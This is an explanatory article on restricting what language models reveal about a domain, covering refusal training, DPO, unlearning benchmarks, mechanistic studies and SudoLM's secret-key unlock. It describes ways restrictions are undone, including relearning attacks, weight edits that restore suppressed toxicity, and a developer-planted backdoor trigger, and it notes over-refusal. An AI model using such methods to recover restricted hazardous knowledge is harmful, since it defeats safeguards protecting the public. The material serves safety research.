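# Restricting What Language Models Reveal in a Knowledge Domain: Preference Optimisation, Unlearning and Their Robustness

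## What it means to restrict a model's knowledge of a domain

A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text and can then answer questions on almost any subject. Its developer would rather it not answer some of them, such as how to make a virus spread more easily or what a private person's medical file contains. To restrict a domain (a field of knowledge or a set of facts) is to train or build the model so that it withholds that domain but still answers questions about everything else. The restriction may apply to every user or only to those without authorisation. Methods differ most in what happens to the knowledge inside the model.

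To illustrate the difference, suppose three models are asked which vitamin reverses the effect of the blood thinner warfarin. The correct answer is vitamin K, but all three reply "I don't know".

A refusing model gives that reply because its developer trained it to turn medical questions away. The fact about vitamin K is still in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine every output. A suppressed model gives the same reply because its developer trained it to make medical answers less likely until they stopped appearing, though its weights still link warfarin to vitamin K. An untaught model never saw medical text, so it has no medical knowledge to recover. These three cases are refusal, suppression and removal, and removal also covers a model that once held the knowledge but no longer has it in its weights.

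Asking the question once does not distinguish the three models, but a little extra training can. A researcher can train each model on a few dozen other medical questions with correct answers, none of them about warfarin, and then ask again. The refusing and suppressed models may now answer "vitamin K", which must have already been in their weights because the new examples did not supply it. The untaught model can only guess, but there are about a dozen vitamins, so it will sometimes guess right. Researchers therefore test with many questions.

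Other writers use slightly different categories. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use only two terms, suppression and removal, and count trained refusals as suppression. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, have three levels: behavioural suppression, where the output stops; "representation-level attenuation", where the internal traces weaken but do not vanish; and true forgetting. Their survey, which focuses on gradient-based weight updates, found no method that reached true forgetting.

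### What training changes

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. Shankar and colleagues describe facts as spread over many parameters and entangled with one another, so that an edit aimed at one fact can disturb others. Restricting parametric knowledge affects only what is in the weights, so a model with a search tool could still fetch the vitamin K fact from a web page.

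A model produces text token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ is therefore a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Most of the training methods for restricting a domain come down to raising this quantity for some responses and lowering it for others.

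The product of token probabilities also shows how a refusal can be shallow. In an invented example, the response "Vitamin K" has probability 0.9 before training. After refusal training, the model nearly always begins "I don't know", and the probability of "Vitamin K" falls below 0.01. That drop may come entirely from the first token. Once the text reads "Vitamin", the probability that "K" follows could still be 0.9. Suppression lowers this second probability too, at least for questions worded like those in the training data. In a model that was never taught the answer, the second probability was never much above chance.

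Developers usually make such changes by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Two sets matter here. The forget set holds examples of the knowledge to restrict, and the retain set holds examples on which behaviour must stay the same. Unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. In the notation of Shankar and colleagues, if $A(\mathcal{D})$ is the model that training procedure $A$ yields from data $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathcal{D}_f$ is the forget set, then unlearning should give a model

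$$M_u \approx A(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{D}_f)$$

The right-hand side is the untaught model. Retraining from scratch without the forget set would produce it, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) points out that this is too expensive for large models. Ordinary fine-tuning is cheap, but according to the paper it may only suppress a behaviour, and it often damages unrelated abilities. Unlearning methods try to approximate the retrained model at roughly the cost of fine-tuning.

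The definition fits a list of documents better than it fits a domain, because a developer who deletes every listed item may still not have removed the domain. Someone who asks a company to delete a record can identify that record, but nobody can identify every sentence that taught a model virology, so a forget set for virology is only a sample. Siddiqui and colleagues add that a model may rebuild missing information by combining harmless facts that remain.

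### Why developers restrict domains

The most discussed reason for restricting a model's knowledge is that some knowledge is dual-use. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of virology, which both vaccine researchers and someone trying to make a pathogen would need. A developer can't withhold the whole field without failing the researchers, or release it without also helping the person making a pathogen.

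Private data raises a different problem because the law may require deletion. European data protection law includes a right to erasure. Shankar and colleagues report that the Italian data protection authority suspended ChatGPT in 2023 and that OpenAI then introduced ways for users to have their data erased. Copyright is a milder case. The usual complaint is that a model reproduces a text word for word, and Shankar and colleagues judge that stopping the output is enough.

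Another motive comes from the computer security principle of least privilege, under which each user has only the access a task needs. A hospital might want one assistant that answers drug-dosing questions for physicians but not for visitors to its public website. This requires a restriction that authorised users can lift with a secret, called a key. The key can be a string in the prompt, as in SudoLM, or an instruction for rearranging the model's weights. The mechanism that controls whether the model uses its knowledge of the domain is called a gate.

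A developer can aim to remove the knowledge completely only if the restriction applies to all users. If some users have a key that unlocks the domain, the knowledge must still be stored somewhere, so the developer has to try to hide it well or keep it in a part of the model that can be detached. GRAM takes the second approach by separating the domain during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

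### Capability control as a goal of its own

Developers mostly treat such restrictions as part of alignment, the work of making a model follow human intentions and values. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that they should be a separate goal, which they call capability control. They say alignment depends on context, because an explanation that is fine in a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and a well-aligned model is supposed to notice the difference. Attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. Capability control would set limits that apply in every context. Detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, for example, would be prohibited no matter who asks or what reason they give.

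If the goal is separate, the methods for reaching it need not all belong to the last stage of training. Siddiqui and colleagues sort them into three layers: choosing the training data, changing the weights or internal activations, and placing filters around the deployed system. They want all three used together because each fails differently. Data filtering misses some material, further training can reverse changes to the weights, and anyone running the model on their own machine can leave the filters off.

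They take up the reply that a perfectly aligned model would need no such limits, and answer that judgement sensitive to context is exactly what a clever reframing works on. I̵t seems a fair answer for the worst cases.̵ 

A restriction that ignores context is harder to justify for dual-use knowledge, because the right response depends on who is asking. Keyed restrictions address this by making access depend on whether the user holds a key, which is context the user cannot invent in the prompt.

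Siddiqui and colleagues also conjecture that capability control, rather than alignment itself, causes most of the loss in general performance after safety training. Their main evidence is over-refusal, where models refuse harmless requests. The conjecture is hard to test because current training mixes the two goals.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic limit access now

Both companies already let vetted users past some restrictions in cybersecurity and biology. They do it by different means.

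OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level screening that normally checks cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model that OpenAI trained from Sol, partly to improve its skill and partly to make it refuse less. OpenAI measured how often each model completed advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains or bypassing authentication. Sol completed 1.5% with the screening on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

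The outer filter hardly mattered on these requests, and nearly all the withholding came from Sol's own trained refusals. The test covers only advanced requests, so it is weak evidence of how often the filter interferes with routine defensive work. Extra skill probably explains only a little of the jump to 95.0%. Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on OpenAI's test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities and on the standard setting of a hard exploit-writing test, so it already had the knowledge it was refusing to share.

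OpenAI has since become stricter with its newest models. According to its help page at the end of November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue and refuse less only under Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval. Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables access and the user switches Daybreak on for the request. For biology, OpenAI again uses a different model. It trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which is based on GPT-5.5, not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, and relies on trusted access as the primary safeguard.

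Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general release, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has different safeguards and goes only to vetted organisations. For the previous version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the safeguards redirect penetration testing, exploit generation and life-science research to the company's Opus models. This affects test scores. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, which has identical weights, scored 60.9%.

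Access to the less restricted version depends on account rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, all requiring identity or business checks, with a cap of 75 users for red teams and 25 for work on critical infrastructure. Administrators on the larger plans assign access by workspace or role, and Anthropic advises them to treat each grant like any other privileged access, in effect applying the principle of least privilege. According to another version of Anthropic's help article, approved users receive "reduced blocking classifiers". Classifiers here are separate models that screen requests or answers. The main model still refuses some of these users' requests because of its training.

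Both companies use account rules to decide who may ask. Anthropic mostly adjusts classifiers around one model, while OpenAI adjusts safeguards and also supplies different models. Neither approach removes the knowledge from the general model, and account checks restrict access to that knowledge only while the weights stay on servers that the company or its partners control.

Drawing the boundary has also been hard. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic describes the change more narrowly, saying that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The warfarin question is one such request.

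### What an attacker can reach

Whether a restriction holds depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker who can only send prompts can reword requests, use role-play or run an automated search for inputs that get past a refusal, but sees only the replies. An attacker with fine-tuning access can also train the model on their own examples, perhaps through a service the developer sells, without seeing the weights. Training a restricted model on a little data to bring the knowledge back is called a relearning attack. An attacker with the full weights can do all of this unobserved, and can also read and edit the model's internal activations or delete chosen weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so everyone has this full access to it.

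Shankar and colleagues use the security terms black-box, grey-box and white-box. The terms fit only roughly, because their grey-box attacker knows the model's family or how its developer restricted it, and can run relearning attacks. They note that most published evaluations of unlearning assume an attacker who can only send prompts, and that a defence can be trusted only against attackers no stronger than those it has been tested against.

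For hazardous knowledge, they hold that only true forgetting is enough. That is right for a model whose weights are public, but it looks too strict for one that stays on a company's servers, where refusals and filters can help as long as nobody steals the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that a restriction that makes recovery harder has value even if a determined expert could undo it, because most real attackers have limited money, skill and time. This is their response to the objection that removal is futile because knowledge in large models is so interconnected. For open-weight models, they put most trust in controlling the training data.

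### How researchers measure a restriction

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, twenty for each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it unlearn some of the authors. Because the authors are invented, they do not appear in the pretraining data, so researchers can make a comparison model that never learned the forgotten authors with little compute, by fine-tuning a fresh copy on only the remaining ones. The benchmark's main score, forget quality, compares the two models. For each question about a forgotten author, researchers calculate the ratio of the probability a model gives to wrong answers to the probability it gives to a correct one. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the two models' ratios come from the same distribution, so a high score means that the test found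 no clear difference between them. TOFU's weakness is that a few thousand recently added facts may be easier to remove from a model than a science it absorbed throughout pretraining.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is closer to the real worry, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and researchers want accuracy to fall towards that figure after unlearning. Suppressing knowledge or removing it can lower accuracy, but training the model to refuse may not lower it at all, because evaluators commonly take the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer and don't let it write a reply.

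Researchers often use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, to check that a model has kept its other knowledge. The average score should barely change. However, the subjects include virology and clinical knowledge, so a developer who restricts medicine should expect some subject scores to drop. The average can also stay steady despite a large loss in a neighbouring field.

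Researchers who test a model under attack usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts whose output reveals restricted knowledge by a stated criterion. The rate will be higher if the judge counts any reply other than a refusal as a success than if it requires a correct answer. An attacker who can try a hundred prompts per question will also succeed on more questions than one who can try only one.

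## Training a model to refuse a domain with direct preference optimisation

A developer who wants a model to refuse medical questions could fine-tune it on examples of refusals. This makes refusals more likely but lowers the probability of the correct answer only as a side effect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) acts on both probabilities at once. It trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to train models on human judgements of which of two replies is better. A developer restricting a domain doesn't need human judges and can select the chosen response by a rule.

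### Building the pairs

Inside the domain, the chosen response is the refusal and the rejected response is the correct answer, so the warfarin question would pair "I don't know" with "Vitamin K". Outside the domain, the developer reverses the order. For a prompt asking which gas plants absorb, the chosen response is "Carbon dioxide" and the rejected one is "I don't know". Without these reversed pairs, a model could fit the data by refusing everything, and excessive refusal remains a risk even with them. A developer who wants a key can add it to some medical prompts and make the answer the chosen response for those prompts.

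The preference pairs are the model's only definition of the domain, so they need to cover questions near its boundary. For example, a question about which vegetables are rich in vitamin K could count as nutrition or as medicine. If the pairs contain nothing like it, the developer has no control over whether the model answers or refuses.

The rejected answers can come from a dataset or from the model itself. In *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*, Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024) took them from the model to replace outdated facts. They prompted the model for its current answer, used that as the rejected response and the new fact as the chosen one, trained for some steps, and then prompted the model again. The same loop could help with refusals, because making "Vitamin K" less likely may not make "phytonadione", another name for the same drug,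 less likely. A fresh sample would show which wording the model now uses.

Rozner and colleagues' results also suggest that this kind of training can be fairly precise. After a series of edits to Llama-3-8B on one question-answering dataset, their method scored about the same as the best fine-tuning baseline for producing the new facts (88.4 against 87.6) but much higher for preserving unrelated knowledge (40.4 against 4.5). They modified DPO in several ways, so plain DPO may not do as well.

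### From preferences to a loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer one response to the other. With $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one,

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

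Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

Before DPO, developers usually fitted a separate reward model to people's comparisons. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is a frozen copy from before this training. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to a whole response, the aim is to find the $\pi$ that maximises

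$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The average is over responses that the model itself produces, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting from the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the expression into

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

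The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one. The average is then a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

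In words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to the reward. The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, it cancels. For the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, the remaining term $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is called the implicit reward, and no separate reward model is necessary. Training maximises the probability of the order given in the data, which means minimising

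$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\rho^+ - \rho^-)\big), \qquad \rho^+ = \log \frac{\pi_\theta^+}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^+}, \qquad \rho^- = \log \frac{\pi_\theta^-}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^-}$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $\pi_\theta^+$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}^+$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give to the chosen response, and the minus signs mark the same quantities for the rejected one. Each log-ratio $\rho$ records how far a response has moved since training began.

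The gradient of this loss shows what each training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(-\beta(\rho^+ - \rho^-)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta \rho^+ - \nabla_\theta \rho^-\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of the bracket shrinks as the gap between the two responses grows, so pairs that the model already separates well have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

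The Bradley-Terry model fits refusal pairs slightly less well than pairs ranked by human judges. When judges disagree, some finite difference in reward can match their rate of disagreement. If the refusal is always preferred, the model has to match a probability of exactly 1, which no finite difference can produce. The loss therefore keeps falling as the difference grows, and the final difference depends on when the developer stops training.

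### Why the refusal can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so very different outcomes can have the same loss. Here are three cases with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Case | Refusal (chosen), $\rho^+$ | Answer (rejected), $\rho^-$ | $\beta(\rho^+ - \rho^-)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Refusal rises | +10 | −20 | 3 | 0.049 |
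| Refusal falls | −10 | −40 | 3 | 0.049 |

These are natural logarithms, so an increase of 10 makes the exact wording of the refusal about 22,000 times as likely as before. This is possible only because a particular sentence usually starts out very unlikely. A decrease of 10 divides the refusal's probability by the same factor, yet the loss is just as low because the answer's probability has fallen much further.

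Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured this in *Gradient-Gated DPO* by training Pythia-410M, a small open-weight model, on human comparisons of chat replies. Log-probability fell by 26.35 for the rejected responses, but it also fell by 11.90 for the chosen responses and by 27.55 for unrelated ones. It rose by 5.85 for the model's most likely output.

They trace the problem to the softmax, the function that converts a model's raw token scores into probabilities. When a training step pushes one token's score down, it raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities. The most likely token's score therefore rises most, and the others become less likely relative to it. If the rejected token is already very unlikely, pushing it further down does little except make the most likely token even more likely. Mouiche and Bahi reproduced the effect in a simple classifier, so it is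 not specific to language models.

In a restricted domain, the model's most likely output may be a wrong answer, or the right answer in different words, rather than the refusal or the rejected answer. A developer should therefore track the probability of the refusal itself, as well as the gap between its probability and that of the rejected answer.

Their remedy, Gate-DPO, weakens the downward push on a rejected response once that response has become unlikely. (This gate acts only during training and is different from one that controls access to a domain.) It multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a number $g$ between 0 and 1:

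$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gate}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\rho^+ - g\rho^-)\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(\alpha(s - \tau)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected response's tokens, and the default settings are $\tau = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 50$. At $s = 0.2$, $g$ is about 0.99 and training is almost ordinary DPO. At $s = 0.02$, $g$ is about 0.018. With that value of $g$ in both, the two trained cases in the table would no longer have equal losses. The loss is 0.30 when the refusal's probability rises and 1.26 when it falls, so the model can lower the loss only by making the refusal more likely.

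On Pythia-410M, this version of Gate-DPO raised the chosen responses by 1.17, and unrelated responses fell by only 1.42. A variant that computes $s$ from the least likely tokens raised the chosen responses by 1.30. The chosen responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Ordinary DPO did little harm on LLaMA-7B with the same chat data, where the chosen responses fell by only 0.06. Other changes to the loss also helped on Pythia-410M. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap rather than an ever larger one, limited the fall in the chosen responses to 0.95, and Cal-DPO, which ties the implicit reward to a fixed target, raised them by 1.03.

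Gating suppresses rejected responses less, which is a bigger drawback for restrictions than for chat. The log-probability of these responses fell by 7.31 instead of 26.35, making them about 1,500 times less likely instead of about 280 billion times. Mouiche and Bahi reasonably see this as healthier for a chat model. A developer hiding hazardous answers might want the extra suppression, although a very low probability for one wording is weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge. Their experiments used general chat preferences, so the effect of gating on refusal training is still unknown.

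### "I don't know" as an unlearning baseline

Unlearning researchers often use "I don't know" training as a baseline, but not all of these baselines use DPO. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave the name "Preference Optimization" to ordinary fine-tuning on the sum of two losses. One loss was for correct answers about the authors the model should remember, and the other was for refusals about the authors it should forget, using 100 phrasings of "I don't know". They also tried the DPO loss itself and found it unstable and difficult to optimise.

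None of the four baselines worked well. When the forget set was 1% of the data (two authors), no method reached a forget quality of 0.05, the usual significance threshold, even after ten passes through it. With larger forget sets, some methods scored well on forgetting but left the model unusable.

Refusal training is at a disadvantage on this measure. Making "I don't know" more likely lowers the probabilities of both wrong and correct answers, so the ratio between them may hardly change. That is a fair reason to rate the method lower if the goal is unlearning, but it does not show that the model fails to refuse.

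Later researchers got DPO to work on TOFU. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) tried many settings for eight unlearning methods on a Llama model with one billion parameters. They combined scores for forgetting, privacy and general usefulness in a harmonic mean. DPO with "I don't know" as the chosen response came fourth, scoring 0.720 at its best setting. Plain fine-tuning on "I don't know" scored 0.000 because it failed the privacy tests, which measure whether an attacker can tell that the forgotten data was in the training set.

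DPO did much worse in SemEval-2025 Task 4, a competition in which teams had to make a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model forget invented stories, invented biographies and real documents. Sabzevari, Molazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *NLPART at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used refusal pairs of the kind described above, with "I don't know" as the chosen response on the forget set and the rejected one on the retain set. Their model scored 0.0 on the main task, 0.0 on resistance to a privacy attack and 0.423 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its final score of 0.141, the average of the three, therefore came entirely from MMLU. A version that used chosen responses written by another model, Phi-4, also scored zero on the first two measures but scored 0.495 on MMLU. The team still finished 11th of 26.

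Sabzevari and colleagues conclude that the model kept what it should and failed to forget the rest, but the zeros alone don't prove this. The main task score is a harmonic mean of twelve results, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. The privacy score is zero whenever the attack perfectly separates the texts the model was meant to forget from texts it was never trained on. That happens if the model still predicts the first group unusually well, or if training has made it predict them unusually badly.

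DPO refusals seem sensitive to tuning, so the two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Lee, Kim and Jo chose the best of many settings on a small model with recently added facts, while Sabzevari and colleagues had a larger model, some real training documents and a one-hour limit on training.

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that consistent refusal can also show an observer which prompts the developer targeted. This hardly matters if the restriction on virology is public, but it matters a great deal if the forget set contains the name of someone who asked a company to delete their data.

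### Does DPO remove a capability or route around it?

In an early study of toxic language, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2-medium using 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic replies, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. They then compared the model's internals before and after training.

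Their explanation depends on the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks in every layer of the network. Each neuron in an MLP block has a key vector and a value vector. The key vector responds to certain patterns in the hidden state, the list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer. The stronger the response, the more of the value vector the neuron adds to the hidden state. Lee, Bai and colleagues found value vectors that make toxic words more likely.

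DPO left those vectors almost unchanged. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. Small changes spread across the layers shifted the hidden state away from the patterns that activate the toxic neurons. To test this, the researchers strengthened the key vectors of just seven of these neurons, which requires access to the weights but no retraining. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model's general language quality stayed the same. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability rather than removed it.

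In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation on four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. When they copied the post-DPO activations of the most toxic neurons into the original model, they reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, about half of which reduced the toxic signal while the others increased it. Copying the activations of all the neurons that reduced it nearly matched or exceeded DPO's full effect.

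So Lee, Bai and colleagues were right that the weights barely change but overstated the role of a few neurons. Yang and colleagues call the harmful capability "thinly masked" and suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the model might bring it back. They infer this from how widely the changes are spread and did not test it. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that standard DPO spreads its weight updates fairly evenly across the layers, with larger updates in MLP blocks than in attention blocks, which move information between tokens.

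*MetaSteer* (2026) uses a simpler approximation, treating DPO as adding one fixed direction to the final hidden state. This is mathematically justified for a single choice between two next tokens, but the direction can differ from one pair to another. A fixed direction might describe a general move away from toxic language, but it cannot fully describe a domain restriction, because shifting the hidden state equally towards refusal for every prompt would make the model refuse everything. The model also has to learn which questions belong to the domain, and it may still answer a medical question unlike those in the training pairs.

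Findings about toxicity, which is a style of writing, might not apply to facts. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B unlearn well-known concepts learned in pretraining. They used DPO and gradient difference, a method that raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. They then restored parts of the original model and scored how far its original output returned, with 1 meaning full recovery. Restoring the value vectors scored less than 0.001, while restoring the neuron activations in the last two or three layers scored at least 0.8. Restoring the attention outputs as well raised the peak score above 0.9.

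The value vectors evidently still worked, and unlearning had mainly changed how the model used them. But the restored activations came from the original model, which could still give the answer, and they may have carried part of it. The experiment is strong evidence that the vectors survived, but weaker evidence that the restricted model could still select the right ones on its own.

Lee, Kim and Jo avoid this problem by copying in the other direction. They take hidden states from the unlearned model, insert them into the original at one layer, and measure how far the probability of the correct answer drops. They repeat this with a model that never learned the fact. Erasure at that layer is

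$$\frac{\text{drop with the unlearned model's states}}{\text{drop with the never-taught model's states}}$$

limited to between 0 and 1. A weighted average over layers gives 0 if the knowledge is intact and 1 if the unlearned model carries no more of it than the never-taught one.

DPO with "I don't know" scored 0.686, and plain fine-tuning on "I don't know" scored 0.251. Including the correct answer as a rejected response therefore seems to do more than teach the model to say "I don't know". But 0.686 is below 0.77, the value that best separated models trained with the facts from models trained without them. Much of the information did disappear from the hidden states, so "bypassed, not removed" seems too simple a description, at least for TOFU's invented authors.

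The average also hides individual failures. One DPO model was trained to forget the answer "historical fiction". The logit lens, a common test that uses the model's own output layer to read its intermediate hidden states, gave an erasure score of 0.801, but copying the same states into the original model gave only 0.209. The information was still in those states, in a form that the output layer could not read directly.

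Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, found a change that could produce such misreadings. They trained three small models on general chat preferences and tested how well a linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses using the hidden states. DPO made the responses harder to tell apart in Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, which they link to a rotation of features that the original and trained models share. A classifier built for the old directions can then miss information that is still present in new ones, so its failure is weak evidence that DPO has removed anything.

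## Unlocking a restricted domain with a secret key in the prompt

Authorised users can lift a restriction only if the restricted knowledge is still in the model's weights, as it is after DPO. The simplest method is to train the model to answer restricted questions only when the prompt contains a secret key.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, used DPO to train models to unlock restricted knowledge when the prompt contains a secret key. They first considered two alternatives. Separate models for experts and the public would need more training and maintenance. A single model with an external filter would often produce answers that mix public and restricted knowledge. The filter might block so many of these answers that ordinary users got no reply even when public knowledge was enough.

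### How SudoLM ties answers to the key

The key is a meaningless string of ten tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary, with word fragments from several languages. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{45}$ possible keys. An authorised user puts the key in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. In one example, the key was in the user's message instead, and the fine-tuned model treated the string as a mix of foreign languages and tried to decipher it.

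Liu and colleagues describe the key as a backdoor trigger. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a certain phrase appears in its input. Attackers usually plant backdoors by slipping examples into the training data. Here the developer plants the backdoor, and the key triggers only an ordinary helpful answer.

Training uses three kinds of preference pair:

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
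|---|---|---|
| Public question | Answer | Refusal |
| Restricted question with the key | Answer | Refusal |
| Restricted question without the key | Refusal | Answer |

Each pair goes into the DPO loss described earlier. Let $a$ be the answer, $r$ the refusal and $c$ the whole prompt. The distance that training has moved the model towards answering is

$$\Delta(c) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid c)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid c)}$$

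For a question $x$ and key $k$, the three losses are then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{public}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta(x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{key}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta(k, x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{no key}} = -\log \sigma\big({-\beta} \Delta(x)\big)$$

Liu and colleagues write out only the first two losses, which alone would not teach a model to refuse. But they describe data in which refusal is the preferred response to a restricted question asked without the key, so the training presumably included the third loss.

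The keyed and keyless pairs can contain the same question in prompts that differ by only ten tokens, but they train the model to prefer opposite responses. If training made "Vitamin K" less likely after the warfarin question regardless of the rest of the prompt, the keyless loss would fall but the keyed loss would rise. The model can lower both only by making its response depend on the key. SudoLM therefore trains the model to refuse unless the key is present, and the keyed pairs preserve the restricted knowledge.

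### Answer quality with the key

Liu and colleagues tested two domains on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B Instruct. For medicine, they used about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors from an online forum and kept 20% for testing. They used GPT-4 to write 1,000 questions unrelated to medicine, which served as the public questions. For the second domain, they taught each model about all 200 of TOFU's invented authors and then restricted access to 20 of them.

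The table compares SudoLM when given the key with ordinary fine-tuning on the same domain without a lock. GPT-4 graded the medical answers out of 100. The TOFU score is ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the reference answer's words that the model reproduces in the same order.

| Model and domain | Answer score, fine-tuned | Answer score, SudoLM | MMLU, original | MMLU, fine-tuned | MMLU, SudoLM |
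|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 82.2 | 84.1 | 45.8 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, medicine | 86.3 | 86.8 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, medicine | 91.8 | 92.5 | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, TOFU | 0.947 | 0.933 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 42.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, TOFU | 0.963 | 0.958 | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, TOFU | 0.983 | 0.976 | 65.2 | 62.7 | 61.5 |

Authorised users lose almost no performance. MMLU scores drop by two to four points in the TOFU experiments, but ordinary fine-tuning lowers scores by about as much, so most of the drop comes from teaching the models about invented authors.

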